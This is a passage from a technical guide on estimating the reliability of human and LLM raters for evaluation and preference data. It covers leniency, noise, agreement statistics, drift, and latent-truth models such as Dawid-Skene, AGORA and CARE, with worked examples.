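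A rater's leniency can also vary with content. Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine models on comments about 14 groups of people, and in 82 of the 126 model-group pairs, the model was significantly more or less severe than its overall severity implied. Calculating leniency separately for each type of prompt would show whether a pipeline has this problem.

For pass/fail criteria, the equivalent figures are the false-positive and false-negative rates, preferably for each criterion. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on constructed science answers for which the correct verdicts were known. The model marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present and 0.1% of the present elements as missing. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove many of the errors.

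### Noise

Hidden repeats give a simple estimate of noise. If a rater scores the same output twice and the errors are independent, the expected squared difference is 2σ², so

σ² = half the average squared difference between repeats

Suppose a rater scores five outputs twice, and the second scores differ from the first by 1, 0, −2, 1 and 0. The squared differences average 1.2, so σ² is half that, 0.6, and σ is about 0.77. Five repeats are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with 25.

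This estimate misses any error that the rater repeats, such as a judge model's constant bonus for bullet points. Anchors reveal such errors because the scatter of a rater's scores around the fitted line reflects both repeated and one-off errors. The scatter also reflects any errors in the agreed scores.

In Sunkavalli's data, lasting disagreements made up almost two-thirds of the noise variance, and repeat runs would have missed them. Repeat runs can seem especially reassuring at a sampling temperature of 0, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable next token. At Sunkavalli's usual temperature of 0.7, the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a judge more consistent without reducing its lasting errors. Zhu recommends also varying the wording of the judge's instructions, since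 repeating the same prompt can't show whether the verdicts depend on that wording.

An overall noise figure doesn't show which outputs a rater finds hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for hard cases among 1,600 news summaries scored on four criteria. They fitted one Rasch model to the scores of eight people and another to the scores of 17 small open-weight models. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far each group's scores were from its Rasch model's predictions.

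People and language models partly agreed on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly agreed on which cases were hard (0.09). When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the larger language models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty. A summary's consistency with its source was harder for the language models to judge, and coherence was harder for people.

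In this study, difficulty means that scores within a group were erratic, so an error shared by the whole group would not count as difficulty. The results are still a good reason to include anchors for every criterion, because a judge that scores coherence well may be unreliable on factual consistency.

### Agreement and shared bias

The simplest agreement statistic is the percentage of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict, but it can be high by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of outputs at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

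κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random raters, κ is 0. An unrelated paper also titled *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that percentage agreement barely distinguished good judge models from poor ones, and it recommends Scott's π, which, like κ, corrects for chance agreement.

Krippendorff's α compares raters' scores directly, so it counts differences in leniency as disagreement, whereas a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores and ignores those differences. If α is low and the rank correlation is high, the raters mainly differ in leniency or in how they use the scale. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judge models had an α of only 0.42 on one metric. The rank correlations were nearly the same as the α values, so the judges differed in more than leniency.

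*Judge's Verdict* (2025) combines both kinds of statistic in a test for judge models. A judge's scores must first correlate well with the human consensus. Its average κ must then be within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801.

None of these statistics measures whether raters who agree are right. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries are poor, 20 of them because they leave out a key figure. Two judges who overlook these omissions but make no other mistakes will pass the same 80 summaries. Their κ is 1, even though they passed half of the poor summaries.

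The hate speech study likely contains a real case of this. On nine of the ten questions, the language models agreed with one another more than people did. One of these questions asked directly whether a comment was hate speech. The models' α on it was 0.86, among their highest, but their agreement with the median human answer was the lowest of all ten questions. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models tend to apply the label whenever negative language appears near a mention of a group.

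People can share a bias as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing a reward model on held-out labels won't reveal a shift shared by the whole workforce, because the test labels contain the same shift. Correlated errors also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. In their example, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the judgments of people in the same group is 0.1. Their labels are then as informative as those of

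1000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement for RLHF raters.

Reliability coefficients from educational testing can also mislead because they depend on the outputs as well as the rater. Zhu calculated one such coefficient, KR-20, as 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts, so it barely reflected the judge's errors. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A developer needs known answers or several versions of the judge to separate the judge's errors from the properties of the test set.

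### Drift

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that exam boards monitor human markers because their severity can change over time. A developer can check raters for the same change by spreading anchors with known scores through each session and comparing the rater's errors on early and late anchors. Average scores alone are less useful, because they also fall if later outputs are worse.

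The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* separates two patterns that a simple comparison might miss. A rater's score can depend on the quality of the previous output, as when an average answer looks poor after an excellent one. Raters can also distinguish good outputs from bad more or less consistently as they learn or tire during a session. The standard Rasch model can't represent this second pattern, because it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Presenting outputs in random order keeps both patterns from systematically favouring one kind of output.

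Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for the effects of strain on raters by checking for drift within sessions, simultaneous changes among many raters, and larger changes on distressing topics. Their hypothesis becomes less plausible if the drift disappears after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Their proposed pilot would measure the tone of three versions of one open model, which could validate the measures but couldn't show that strain on raters caused any difference. Showing that would take a controlled experiment or data on individual raters, which their employers rarely release.

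Sunkavalli measured five changes between judge-model versions, and average scores shifted by at least 19 points in each. The largest shift was a 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Some newer models were more lenient and others more severe, so a developer can't predict the direction of a shift.

A developer can detect most such changes by scoring a small fixed set of outputs with both versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test would have detected four of Sunkavalli's five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays, because the difference on a single essay varied by 47 points or more.

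Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity could change while agreement stayed the same. Monitoring agreement can therefore also reveal an update, but it requires more essays and doesn't show how far or in which direction scores have moved.

The developer should score the fixed set before an update is due. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4. After that, a developer in the same position could not have used it to score new essays and link its scores to a replacement's. Cost is rarely an obstacle with judge models. The whole audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

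### The raters behind the top scores

These checks measure raters across the whole range of output quality, but selection depends on the highest scores. A developer can check those scores directly by comparing each rater's share of the top-scored outputs with their share of all outputs, then having different raters rescore those top outputs.

Suppose four raters each score 500 random outputs, and the developer plans to keep the 100 highest-scoring of the 2,000. Two raters are careful (σ = 0.5), one is equally precise but adds a point to every score, and one is erratic (σ = 2). If all four were alike, each would supply about 25 of the top 100, and a rater's count would rarely fall outside 17 to 33 by chance. The table gives the counts and averages the simple rater model predicts, with careful raters doing the rescoring.

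| Rater | Outputs scored | Outputs in the top 100 | Share of top ÷ share of all | Average original score in the top 100 | Average fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful 1 | 500 | 4 | 0.16 | 3.05 | 2.44 |
| Careful 2 | 500 | 4 | 0.16 | 3.05 | 2.44 |
| Lenient | 500 | 34 | 1.36 | 3.16 | 1.73 |
| Erratic | 500 | 58 | 2.32 | 3.76 | 0.75 |

The lenient and erratic raters scored 92 of the top 100 outputs. After rescoring, the average score of the top 100 falls from 3.50 to 1.22. Some of that drop comes from the optimizer's curse, which accounts for a drop of 0.61 even among the outputs that careful raters scored.

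To find out how much of the fall comes from leniency, the developer can also have the fresh raters rescore a random sample of each rater's outputs. The lenient rater's scores fall by a full point in this sample too, while the erratic rater's don't fall on average. After the developer subtracts that point from the lenient rater's original scores, the rater's top outputs average 2.16 originally and 1.73 when rescored, a ratio of 0.80. The erratic rater's top outputs average 3.76 originally and 0.75 when rescored, a ratio of 0.20. These ratios are the two raters' reliabilities, so they measure how far the developer should trust a high score from each rater.

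The lowest scores can also help distinguish erratic raters from lenient ones, without any rescoring. The erratic rater gives about 78 of the 100 lowest scores, and the lenient rater only about one. A rater overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores is probably erratic, while one overrepresented only among the highest is probably lenient.

The careful raters have a low share of the top-scoring outputs here because outputs scored by the other raters take most of the places, so a low share is not a fault in itself. A severe rater, or one who gives nearly every output the same score, would also have a low share. Rescoring some outputs from just below the cut-off would show whether good ones are being excluded.

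The fresh raters should not see the original scores or know which outputs scored highest. If the original rater was a judge model, at least some of the fresh raters should be people or models from another family, because a similar judge may make the same errors. If the developer didn't assign outputs at random, the shares are comparable only within one type of prompt and one source of outputs.

A reward model's predicted score can't be traced to a single rater, so there are no shares to compare. New raters can still rescore the outputs with the highest predicted rewards, which would reveal overestimates before the language model trains on them.

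An unusual result in any of these checks is a reason to look more closely at the rater, but not to remove them automatically, since they may legitimately disagree with the other raters.

### The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF

Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF using Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that a classifier's predictions confidently contradict. That share is not a rater error rate, because each label applies to a single text, and a rater can correctly reject a good answer in favor of a better one.

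Even if raters made no mistakes, this effect could make 25% of their labels look wrong. Suppose that a perfect classifier calls a text good if it is better than the median, and that the two answers in each pair are independent. Both answers are then good in a quarter of the pairs and both are bad in another quarter. In each of these pairs, which make up half of the total, one of the two labels contradicts the classifier.

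Answers to the same prompt often have similar quality, which makes such pairs more common. If quality is normally distributed with a correlation of ρ between the two answers, the share of labels that look wrong is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

With a correlation of 0.77, this calculation gives 39% even if the raters make no errors. The flagged share therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many comparisons in HH-RLHF are wrong. The calculation doesn't show that the comparisons are right, though, because the real classifier was imperfect and Cleanlab flags only confident contradictions. The flags could still help choose which samples people should check first.

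Having several fresh raters judge a random sample of the comparisons would give a better estimate of the error rate. Their disagreement with the original labels would overstate that rate, because they make mistakes too. If the original rater and a fresh one are each wrong 15% of the time, independently, they disagree on about 26% of comparisons. Taking the majority of the fresh judgments reduces this problem, and anchors would show how accurate the fresh raters are.

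A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also puts an upper bound on the rate of random labeling errors. If 39% of the labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them, so accuracy above 61% would rule out that error rate. It would not rule out errors that follow a pattern, because a reward model can learn the pattern and predict the wrong labels too.

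## Estimating reliability without an answer key: the Dawid-Skene model and its successors

Anchor items take work to prepare because people have to agree on the quality of each one. If several raters label the same outputs, a developer can also estimate each rater's accuracy without anchors by looking at which raters disagree with each other.

### What disagreement reveals

Suppose three raters each mark the same 100 outputs as good or poor. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time, for good and poor outputs alike, and their mistakes are independent. The developer sees only the labels, which on average fall into these patterns:

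| Pattern | Outputs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| Rater 1 disagrees with the other two | 18 |
| Rater 2 disagrees with the other two | 24 |
| Rater 3 disagrees with the other two | 24 |

Rater 1 is the odd one out least often, which suggests that rater 1 is the most accurate. The agreement rates show by how much. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging gives

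2 × P(agree) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Let c stand for 2p − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 34 + 24 = 58 outputs, raters 1 and 3 also agree on 58, and raters 2 and 3 agree on 34 + 18 = 52. The three equations are therefore

c₁c₂ = 0.16, c₁c₃ = 0.16, c₂c₃ = 0.04

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and rater 1's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 60% for the other two. Two raters would not be enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

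The calculation needs a lot of data when some raters are weak. Raters 2 and 3 agree only 2 percentage points more often than they would if both were guessing. With 500 outputs, the observed agreement rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the estimate of rater 1's accuracy could be far off. With 10,000 outputs, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

### The model and its algorithm

The standard version of this idea comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate the error rates of the people who compile patient records without knowing the patients' true responses.

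In the Dawid-Skene model, each output i has one true label, which nobody observes, and a share π_k of outputs has the true label k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix C_j, whose entry C_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater gives the label l to an output whose true label is k. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among outputs with the same true label, knowing one rater's label doesn't help predict another's.

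Writing y_ij for the label that rater j gave output i, the probability of all the observed labels is

likelihood = ∏_i Σ_k π_k × ∏_j C_j(k, y_ij)

Conditional independence allows the formula to multiply the raters' probabilities. The formula sums over every possible true label because the real one is unknown. If a rater skipped an output, the developer leaves out that rater's factor.

Expectation-maximization (EM) searches for the values that make the likelihood as large as possible by alternating between two steps. The expectation step treats the confusion matrices as known and calculates the probability that output i has the true label k:

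T_i(k) = π_k × ∏_j C_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m × ∏_j C_j(m, y_ij)

The maximization step treats these probabilities as known and re-estimates the raters and the label shares:

C_j(k, l) = (sum of T_i(k) over outputs that rater j labelled l) / (sum of T_i(k) over all outputs that rater j labelled)

π_k = average of T_i(k) over all outputs

The first round usually starts with the share of votes that each label received. No round can lower the likelihood, and the developer stops when it barely rises. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce that risk in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* by first calculating a good starting point with a different method.

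Few developers need to program the model themselves. The documentation for Stan, a statistical modelling language, includes a worked version, and the data-labelling company Toloka includes the model in its Python library Crowd-Kit. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes a package for the statistics language R.

### Overruling a majority

Take an output that rater 1 labels A and raters 2 and 3 label B. Majority vote gives B. If both labels are equally common and the accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the expectation step compares

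A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

and gives A a probability of 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8. In this two-label case, the calculation amounts to a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right. That is 2.20 for rater 1 and 0.41 for each of the others, so six raters of 60% accuracy would have to agree to outvote rater 1. Over many outputs, majority vote among these three is right 79% of the time, while rater 1 alone is right 90% of the time.

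The developer doesn't know the accuracies at the start, so suppose EM begins with 70% for everyone. When all three raters agree, the chance that they are right is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93%. When one disagrees, the chance that the other two are right is 70%. The maximization step then counts how many of each rater's 100 labels are probably correct:

rater 1: 34 × 0.93 + 18 × 0.3 + 48 × 0.7 = 70.5

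raters 2 and 3: 34 × 0.93 + 24 × 0.3 + 42 × 0.7 = 68.1 each

After one round, the estimates have moved slightly in the right direction, to 70.5%, 68.1% and 68.1%. After ten rounds they are 76%, 64% and 64%. Rater 1 starts to outweigh the other two combined only after the eleventh round, so a developer who stops EM after ten would get the same labels as from majority vote. With further rounds, the estimates slowly approach 90%, 60% and 60%.

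This example gives each rater a single accuracy, but a full confusion matrix also captures leniency. Suppose an automatic checker passes 99% of good outputs and 40% of poor ones. Poor outputs are then 60 times as likely as good ones to fail, so a fail is strong evidence that an output is poor. A pass is much weaker evidence that an output is good, since good outputs are only about 2.5 times as likely as poor ones to pass.

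### How much it gains over majority vote

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the two methods on simulated labels. Each run had twelve raters and 1,500 items with two possible labels. Five raters were experts (85 to 97% accurate), five were mediocre (58 to 72%), and two were adversarial (35 to 50%). The table gives the share of true labels that each method recovered, averaged over 60 runs.

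| Simulated raters | Majority vote, 3 labels per item | Dawid-Skene, 3 labels | Majority vote, 7 labels | Dawid-Skene, 7 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With two adversarial raters | 81.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Mediocre raters in their place | 85.4% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| With two adversarial raters, and all raters missing positives more often | 79.4% | 88.1% | 86.8% | 97.5% |

With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene's lead is 7 points, but it shrinks to about 3 without the adversarial raters. Much of the lead therefore comes from discounting or reversing the labels of raters who are wrong at least half the time. A developer who has already removed such raters should expect a smaller lead.

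The last row shows that the model can correct some biases that all raters share. Every rater in that row is too quick to label an item negative. Majority vote can't correct this, but Dawid-Skene can, because the raters miss different positives and their disagreements show how often each rater misses one.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule that a real labelling system had used. Each rater's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when the rater agrees with the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, within limits of 0 and 2. With three labels per item, the rule did no better than majority vote. Even a mediocre rater agrees with the majority more than half the time, so the mediocre raters rose to the same maximum weight as the experts.

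The simulation suits Dawid-Skene because the raters' mistakes are independent by construction and each rater supplies at least 375 labels, while the model has to estimate only two error rates per rater.

### MACE, GLAD and ordered scores

On a scale with K categories, each rater's confusion matrix has K × (K − 1) free probabilities, which is 20 on a five-point scale. Later models describe each rater with fewer numbers or add something the matrix leaves out.

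MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, assumes that for each output, rater j either gives the true label, with probability θ_j, or spams by picking a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the output. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per rater instead of the 20 in Dawid-Skene. A rater who spams 40% of the time, always with "good", would pass every good output and 40% of the poor ones. The model can't represent a careful rater who tends to confuse two neighbouring categories, or one who reverses the labels.

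GLAD, from Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, gives each output a difficulty. With two labels, the chance that a rater is right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × ease))

where ability belongs to the rater and ease to the output. On an output with an ease of 1, the three raters from the example have their usual accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. On one with an ease of 0.2, the accuracies are 61%, 52% and 52%. The disputed output would still get the label A, but with a probability of 57% instead of 80%. GLAD also marks raters down less for mistakes on hard outputs.

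Difficulty matters for Dawid-Skene too, because it makes raters' mistakes coincide. Suppose all raters are 95% accurate on easy outputs and 55% accurate on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 75%, so if their mistakes were independent, two raters would both be wrong on about 6% of outputs. Instead, they are both wrong on about 10%. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid-Skene fails to reproduce the patterns in real rating data, and they add three properties of each item to the model: how difficult it is, how sharply it separates good raters from weak ones, and how easy it is to guess.

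None of the earlier models uses the order of a rating scale. To Dawid-Skene, a 4 is no closer to a 5 than to a 1. The graded-response model from educational testing does use the order. A rater gives an output of quality q a score of at least k with probability

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × q − t_k))

where a is the rater's discrimination and t_k is the threshold for the score k. A lenient rater has low thresholds. Suppose two judges have a = 2, and the threshold for a 4 out of 5 is 1 for the strict judge and −1 for the lenient one. An average output (q = 0) gets at least a 4 from the strict judge 27% of the time and from the lenient one 73% of the time. A third judge with a = 0.2 and a threshold of 0 gives an average output at least a 4 half the time, and a good output (q = 1) only 55% of the time, so a high score from this judge means almost nothing.

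The formula has no separate term for noise, so discrimination here corresponds to the ratio a/σ in the simple rater model. A low value can therefore also mean that the rater is erratic. The Rasch model has thresholds too, but it doesn't include a separate discrimination for each rater.

### AGORA: a graded-response model for judge models

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies the graded-response model to panels of language-model judges that score the same outputs. Each judge has its own discrimination and thresholds for each criterion, such as coherence or relevance, so its scores can carry a lot of weight on one criterion and little on another. *AGORA* also estimates how strongly quality on one criterion correlates with quality on the others. If coherent summaries tend to be relevant, the coherence scores help estimate relevance.

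Fitting uses the same two steps as Dawid-Skene, except that the hidden quantity is a position on a continuous scale. The expectation step calculates the probability of each quality level for each output, and the maximization step re-estimates the judges' parameters. An output's final score depends on its expected quality, which is roughly a weighted average of the quality implied by each judge's score after adjusting for that judge's thresholds. The weights grow with the square of discrimination, so a judge that discriminates half as strongly as another gets about a quarter of the weight.

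Ahn proves that the advantage of weighting judges over taking a plain mean grows with the differences between them. In one example, five judges' scores correlate with quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean of their standardised scores has a reliability of 0.74, and the best possible weights would raise it to 0.79. But the developer has to estimate those weights, and with too few outputs the estimation errors lower reliability by more than the weighting raises it. In simulations of this example, the estimated weights beat the mean 47% of the time with 25 outputs and 96% of the time with 100. Doubling the relative spread of the judges' correlations cuts the number of outputs needed to about a quarter.

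With two categories, Dawid-Skene and the ordered model are equivalent if quality has only two levels. With five categories and five levels of quality, both models are correct, but Dawid-Skene has four times as many numbers to estimate per judge. In simulations with at least 2,000 outputs, estimation error reduced its accuracy by roughly ten times as much as the ordered model's. The loss was still small. With 2,000 outputs, squared correlation fell by about 0.02 for Dawid-Skene and 0.002 for the ordered model.

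Ahn then tested the methods on three collections of human-rated outputs: news summaries (SummEval), chat responses (Topical-Chat) and English-German translations (WMT22). Ten language models scored every output, and Ahn drew 100 random panels of five models. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the human ratings, for random sets of 50 outputs and for the full collections. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five scores for each output.

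| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all 1,600 | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all 360 | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| MACE | 0.528 | 0.540 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.443 | 0.434 |
| GLAD | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
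| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA comes first in every column. Dawid-Skene does worse than the plain mean on all three sets of 50 outputs and better on all three full collections, which fits the theory that it needs more data. AGORA's lead over Dawid-Skene shrinks from about 0.03 with 50 outputs to between 0.001 and 0.012 on the full collections.

The gains over simple methods are consistent but small. The largest improvement over the plain mean is 0.027, and the trimmed mean, which estimates nothing, achieves two-thirds of that improvement on the 50 SummEval outputs. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others did slightly better than AGORA on the 50 translations (0.452). Ahn removed parts of AGORA and found that the discriminations contributed more than the correlations between criteria.

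In this comparison, MACE and GLAD ran for at most ten rounds, which may have been too few, as the three-rater example suggests. Errors in the human ratings lower all the correlations, but they should not change how the methods rank if they are unrelated to the judges' errors.

A single good judge can do about as well as a panel. Gemma 4 31B alone had a correlation of 0.566 on the full SummEval collection, and AGORA averaged 0.568 across random panels. But a developer would need human ratings to know which judge to pick. Picking the judge that agreed most with the others, which requires no human ratings, gave 0.560 on SummEval, but on Topical-Chat it gave 0.672, which was worse than the plain mean.

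### Too few labels, or too little overlap

With 50 outputs and a five-point scale, each rater's 50 labels are spread over a table of 25 cells, so some cells will be empty by chance. This is particularly harmful when it produces an estimate of zero. For example, if a rater using only the labels "good" and "poor" labelled eight poor outputs and never called one good, the estimated probability of that mistake is 0/8. Whenever this rater says "good", the model then gives "poor" a probability of zero, however many other raters choose it. Adding one imaginary label to each cell prevents this by raising the estimate to 1/10.

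If every output has only one label, labeling more outputs the same way doesn't help estimate rater reliability, because there are no disagreements to learn from. Even when outputs are assigned to raters at random, a lenient rater and one who guesses can have the same pass rate.

Raters' reliability can be estimated even if each rater labels only some of the outputs. If each rater is as accurate on good outputs as on poor ones, two labels per output are enough for three raters, as long as each pair of raters shares some outputs. Estimating separate error rates for good and poor outputs requires three labels on at least some outputs. A developer can therefore have several raters label a few hundred randomly chosen outputs, estimate their confusion matrices, and use those matrices to interpret single labels on the rest.

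### Label switching and a wrong majority

The likelihood doesn't determine which hidden label means "good". Raters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce the same patterns of agreement as raters with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% if every item's true label is reversed. Statisticians call this label switching. With five unordered labels, there are 120 equivalent ways to name them. Starting EM from the vote shares usually leads to the correct naming, because the majority is usually right.

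Starting EM from majority vote leads to the reversed solution if most raters are worse than chance. Suppose one rater is 90% accurate and two others misread the rubric and are 30% accurate. Majority vote is then right only 47% of the time, and EM will probably estimate their accuracies as 10%, 70% and 70%. AGORA also relies on the average judge, because it requires every discrimination to be positive and reverses its quality scale if the scale correlates negatively with the mean score. A few anchors are enough to detect a complete reversal.

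### Judges that share mistakes

A majority can also be wrong only on particular outputs, when several judges make the same mistakes. Return to the three-rater equations, but let raters 2 and 3 be near-copies of one judge model that is right 70% of the time, and suppose that they always give the same label. Rater 1 is still 90% accurate and independent. Raters 2 and 3 agree on every output, and rater 1 agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of outputs, so

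c₁c₂ = 0.32, c₁c₃ = 0.32, c₂c₃ = 1

The solution is c₁ = 0.32 and c₂ = c₃ = 1, which gives fitted accuracies of 66% for the best rater and 100% for the two copies. Majority vote would also have followed the copies and been right 70% of the time, but Dawid-Skene adds false certainty by giving each of their labels a probability of 1. Rating more outputs won't help, because these values already fit the agreement rates perfectly.

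Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, call this kind of misleading consensus "correlation collapse". On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority of their 17 judges was wrong 23% of the time. If the judges were equally accurate and their errors independent, that rate would mean each judge was right only about 59% of the time. It is more likely that the judges shared errors, including errors on questions that were hard for all of them.

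Some majority decisions are wrong even when Dawid-Skene assigns them low uncertainty. Ba and colleagues ranked MMLU items by that uncertainty, and 9% of the majority decisions were wrong in the half with the lowest uncertainty. On Chatbot Arena, where people's preferences serve as the answers, the error rate was 22% in that half, compared with 34% for all items. Ba and colleagues' own risk score also uses how far each judge's stated probabilities depart from a prediction based on the other judges and, where available, how much verdicts change when the prompt changes. In the half with the lowest risk scores, the error rates were 6% on MMLU and 20% on Chatbot Arena.

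AGORA makes the same independence assumption. About 40 of Ahn's 100 panels for each collection included two models from one family, and AGORA beat the plain mean in 96% of those panels on average. This shows that the weights remain useful when some judges are related, but it doesn't rule out harm from shared errors, because those errors affect the mean too. Ahn notes that AGORA inherits any bias that all judges share.

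### CARE: modelling what judges have in common

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden factors other than quality. Judges' scores might all rise with response length, for example, and a model with only one hidden factor would wrongly count some of that shared variation as quality.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how closely two judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges. It splits this matrix into two parts. One is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. The other has a simple structure that can arise when a few hidden factors affect many judges at once.

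The method has two versions. CARE-SVD, for continuous scores, treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they reflect it. CARE-Tensor uses the sparse part to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between groups. These groups take the place of the three raters in the first example. CARE-Tensor has four hidden types of output instead of Dawid-Skene's two, good and poor, because either type may or may not have the distracting property.

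Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. On six collections with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than the mean, majority vote and two other methods. The table gives accuracy on six collections with two possible labels.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
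| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene beats majority vote on three datasets, but on the two PKU datasets it scores about 15 points below majority vote and not much better than guessing. Shared errors could cause this, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. CARE-Tensor beats both methods on all six datasets. CARE-SVD is the best of the four methods on two datasets and the worst on SHP.

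Another test shows how the judges on a panel can share a weakness. The researchers gave judges a correct reference answer and one of six worthless responses, such as the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Majority vote accepted each of the six as correct between 44% and 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted two of them and accepted the other four between 37% and 50% of the time.

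CARE may need a large panel of judges. In Ahn's tests with five judges, it did no better than the plain mean on any of the 50-output sets, although it did slightly better on the full collections. Five judges provide little information for separating quality from other factors, and Ahn used CARE's default settings.

Treating the strongest shared factor as quality is also an assumption. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to accuracy, the strongest factor will be length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated anchors to pick the right factor when this is a risk. Anchors can also show that the fitted accuracies of the two copied judges are too high. A judge with a fitted accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 70% would make about seven or eight mistakes on 25 anchors.

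## Estimating reliability from pairwise preferences

The Dawid-Skene model works on labels, but most preference data records only which of two outputs a rater chose. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores, and several extensions of it estimate each rater's reliability along with the scores. Raters whose choices fit the ranking implied by everyone's choices get a high reliability, and their choices count for more. Random choices shrink the gaps between scores in a model that treats all raters alike, whereas the extended models can attribute the randomness to particular raters.

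### Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann-rational model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which treats each choice as a mixture of a correct preference and a reversed one. Writing gap for r_A − r_B, the difference between the outputs' scores,

P(A beats B) = η / (1 + e^−gap) + (1 − η) / (1 + e^gap)

A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 picks at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes the formula as a combination of Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry and points out that even a fully reliable rater makes mistakes. When the gap is 2, a rater with η = 1 picks the worse output 12% of the time.

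The Boltzmann-rational model instead multiplies the gap by a rater parameter, β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

| β | Kind of rater | Chance of choosing the better output when the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the ordinary model | 88% |
| 0.25 | Responds weakly to quality | 62% |
| 0 | Picks at random | 50% |
| −1 | Reverses every preference | 12% |

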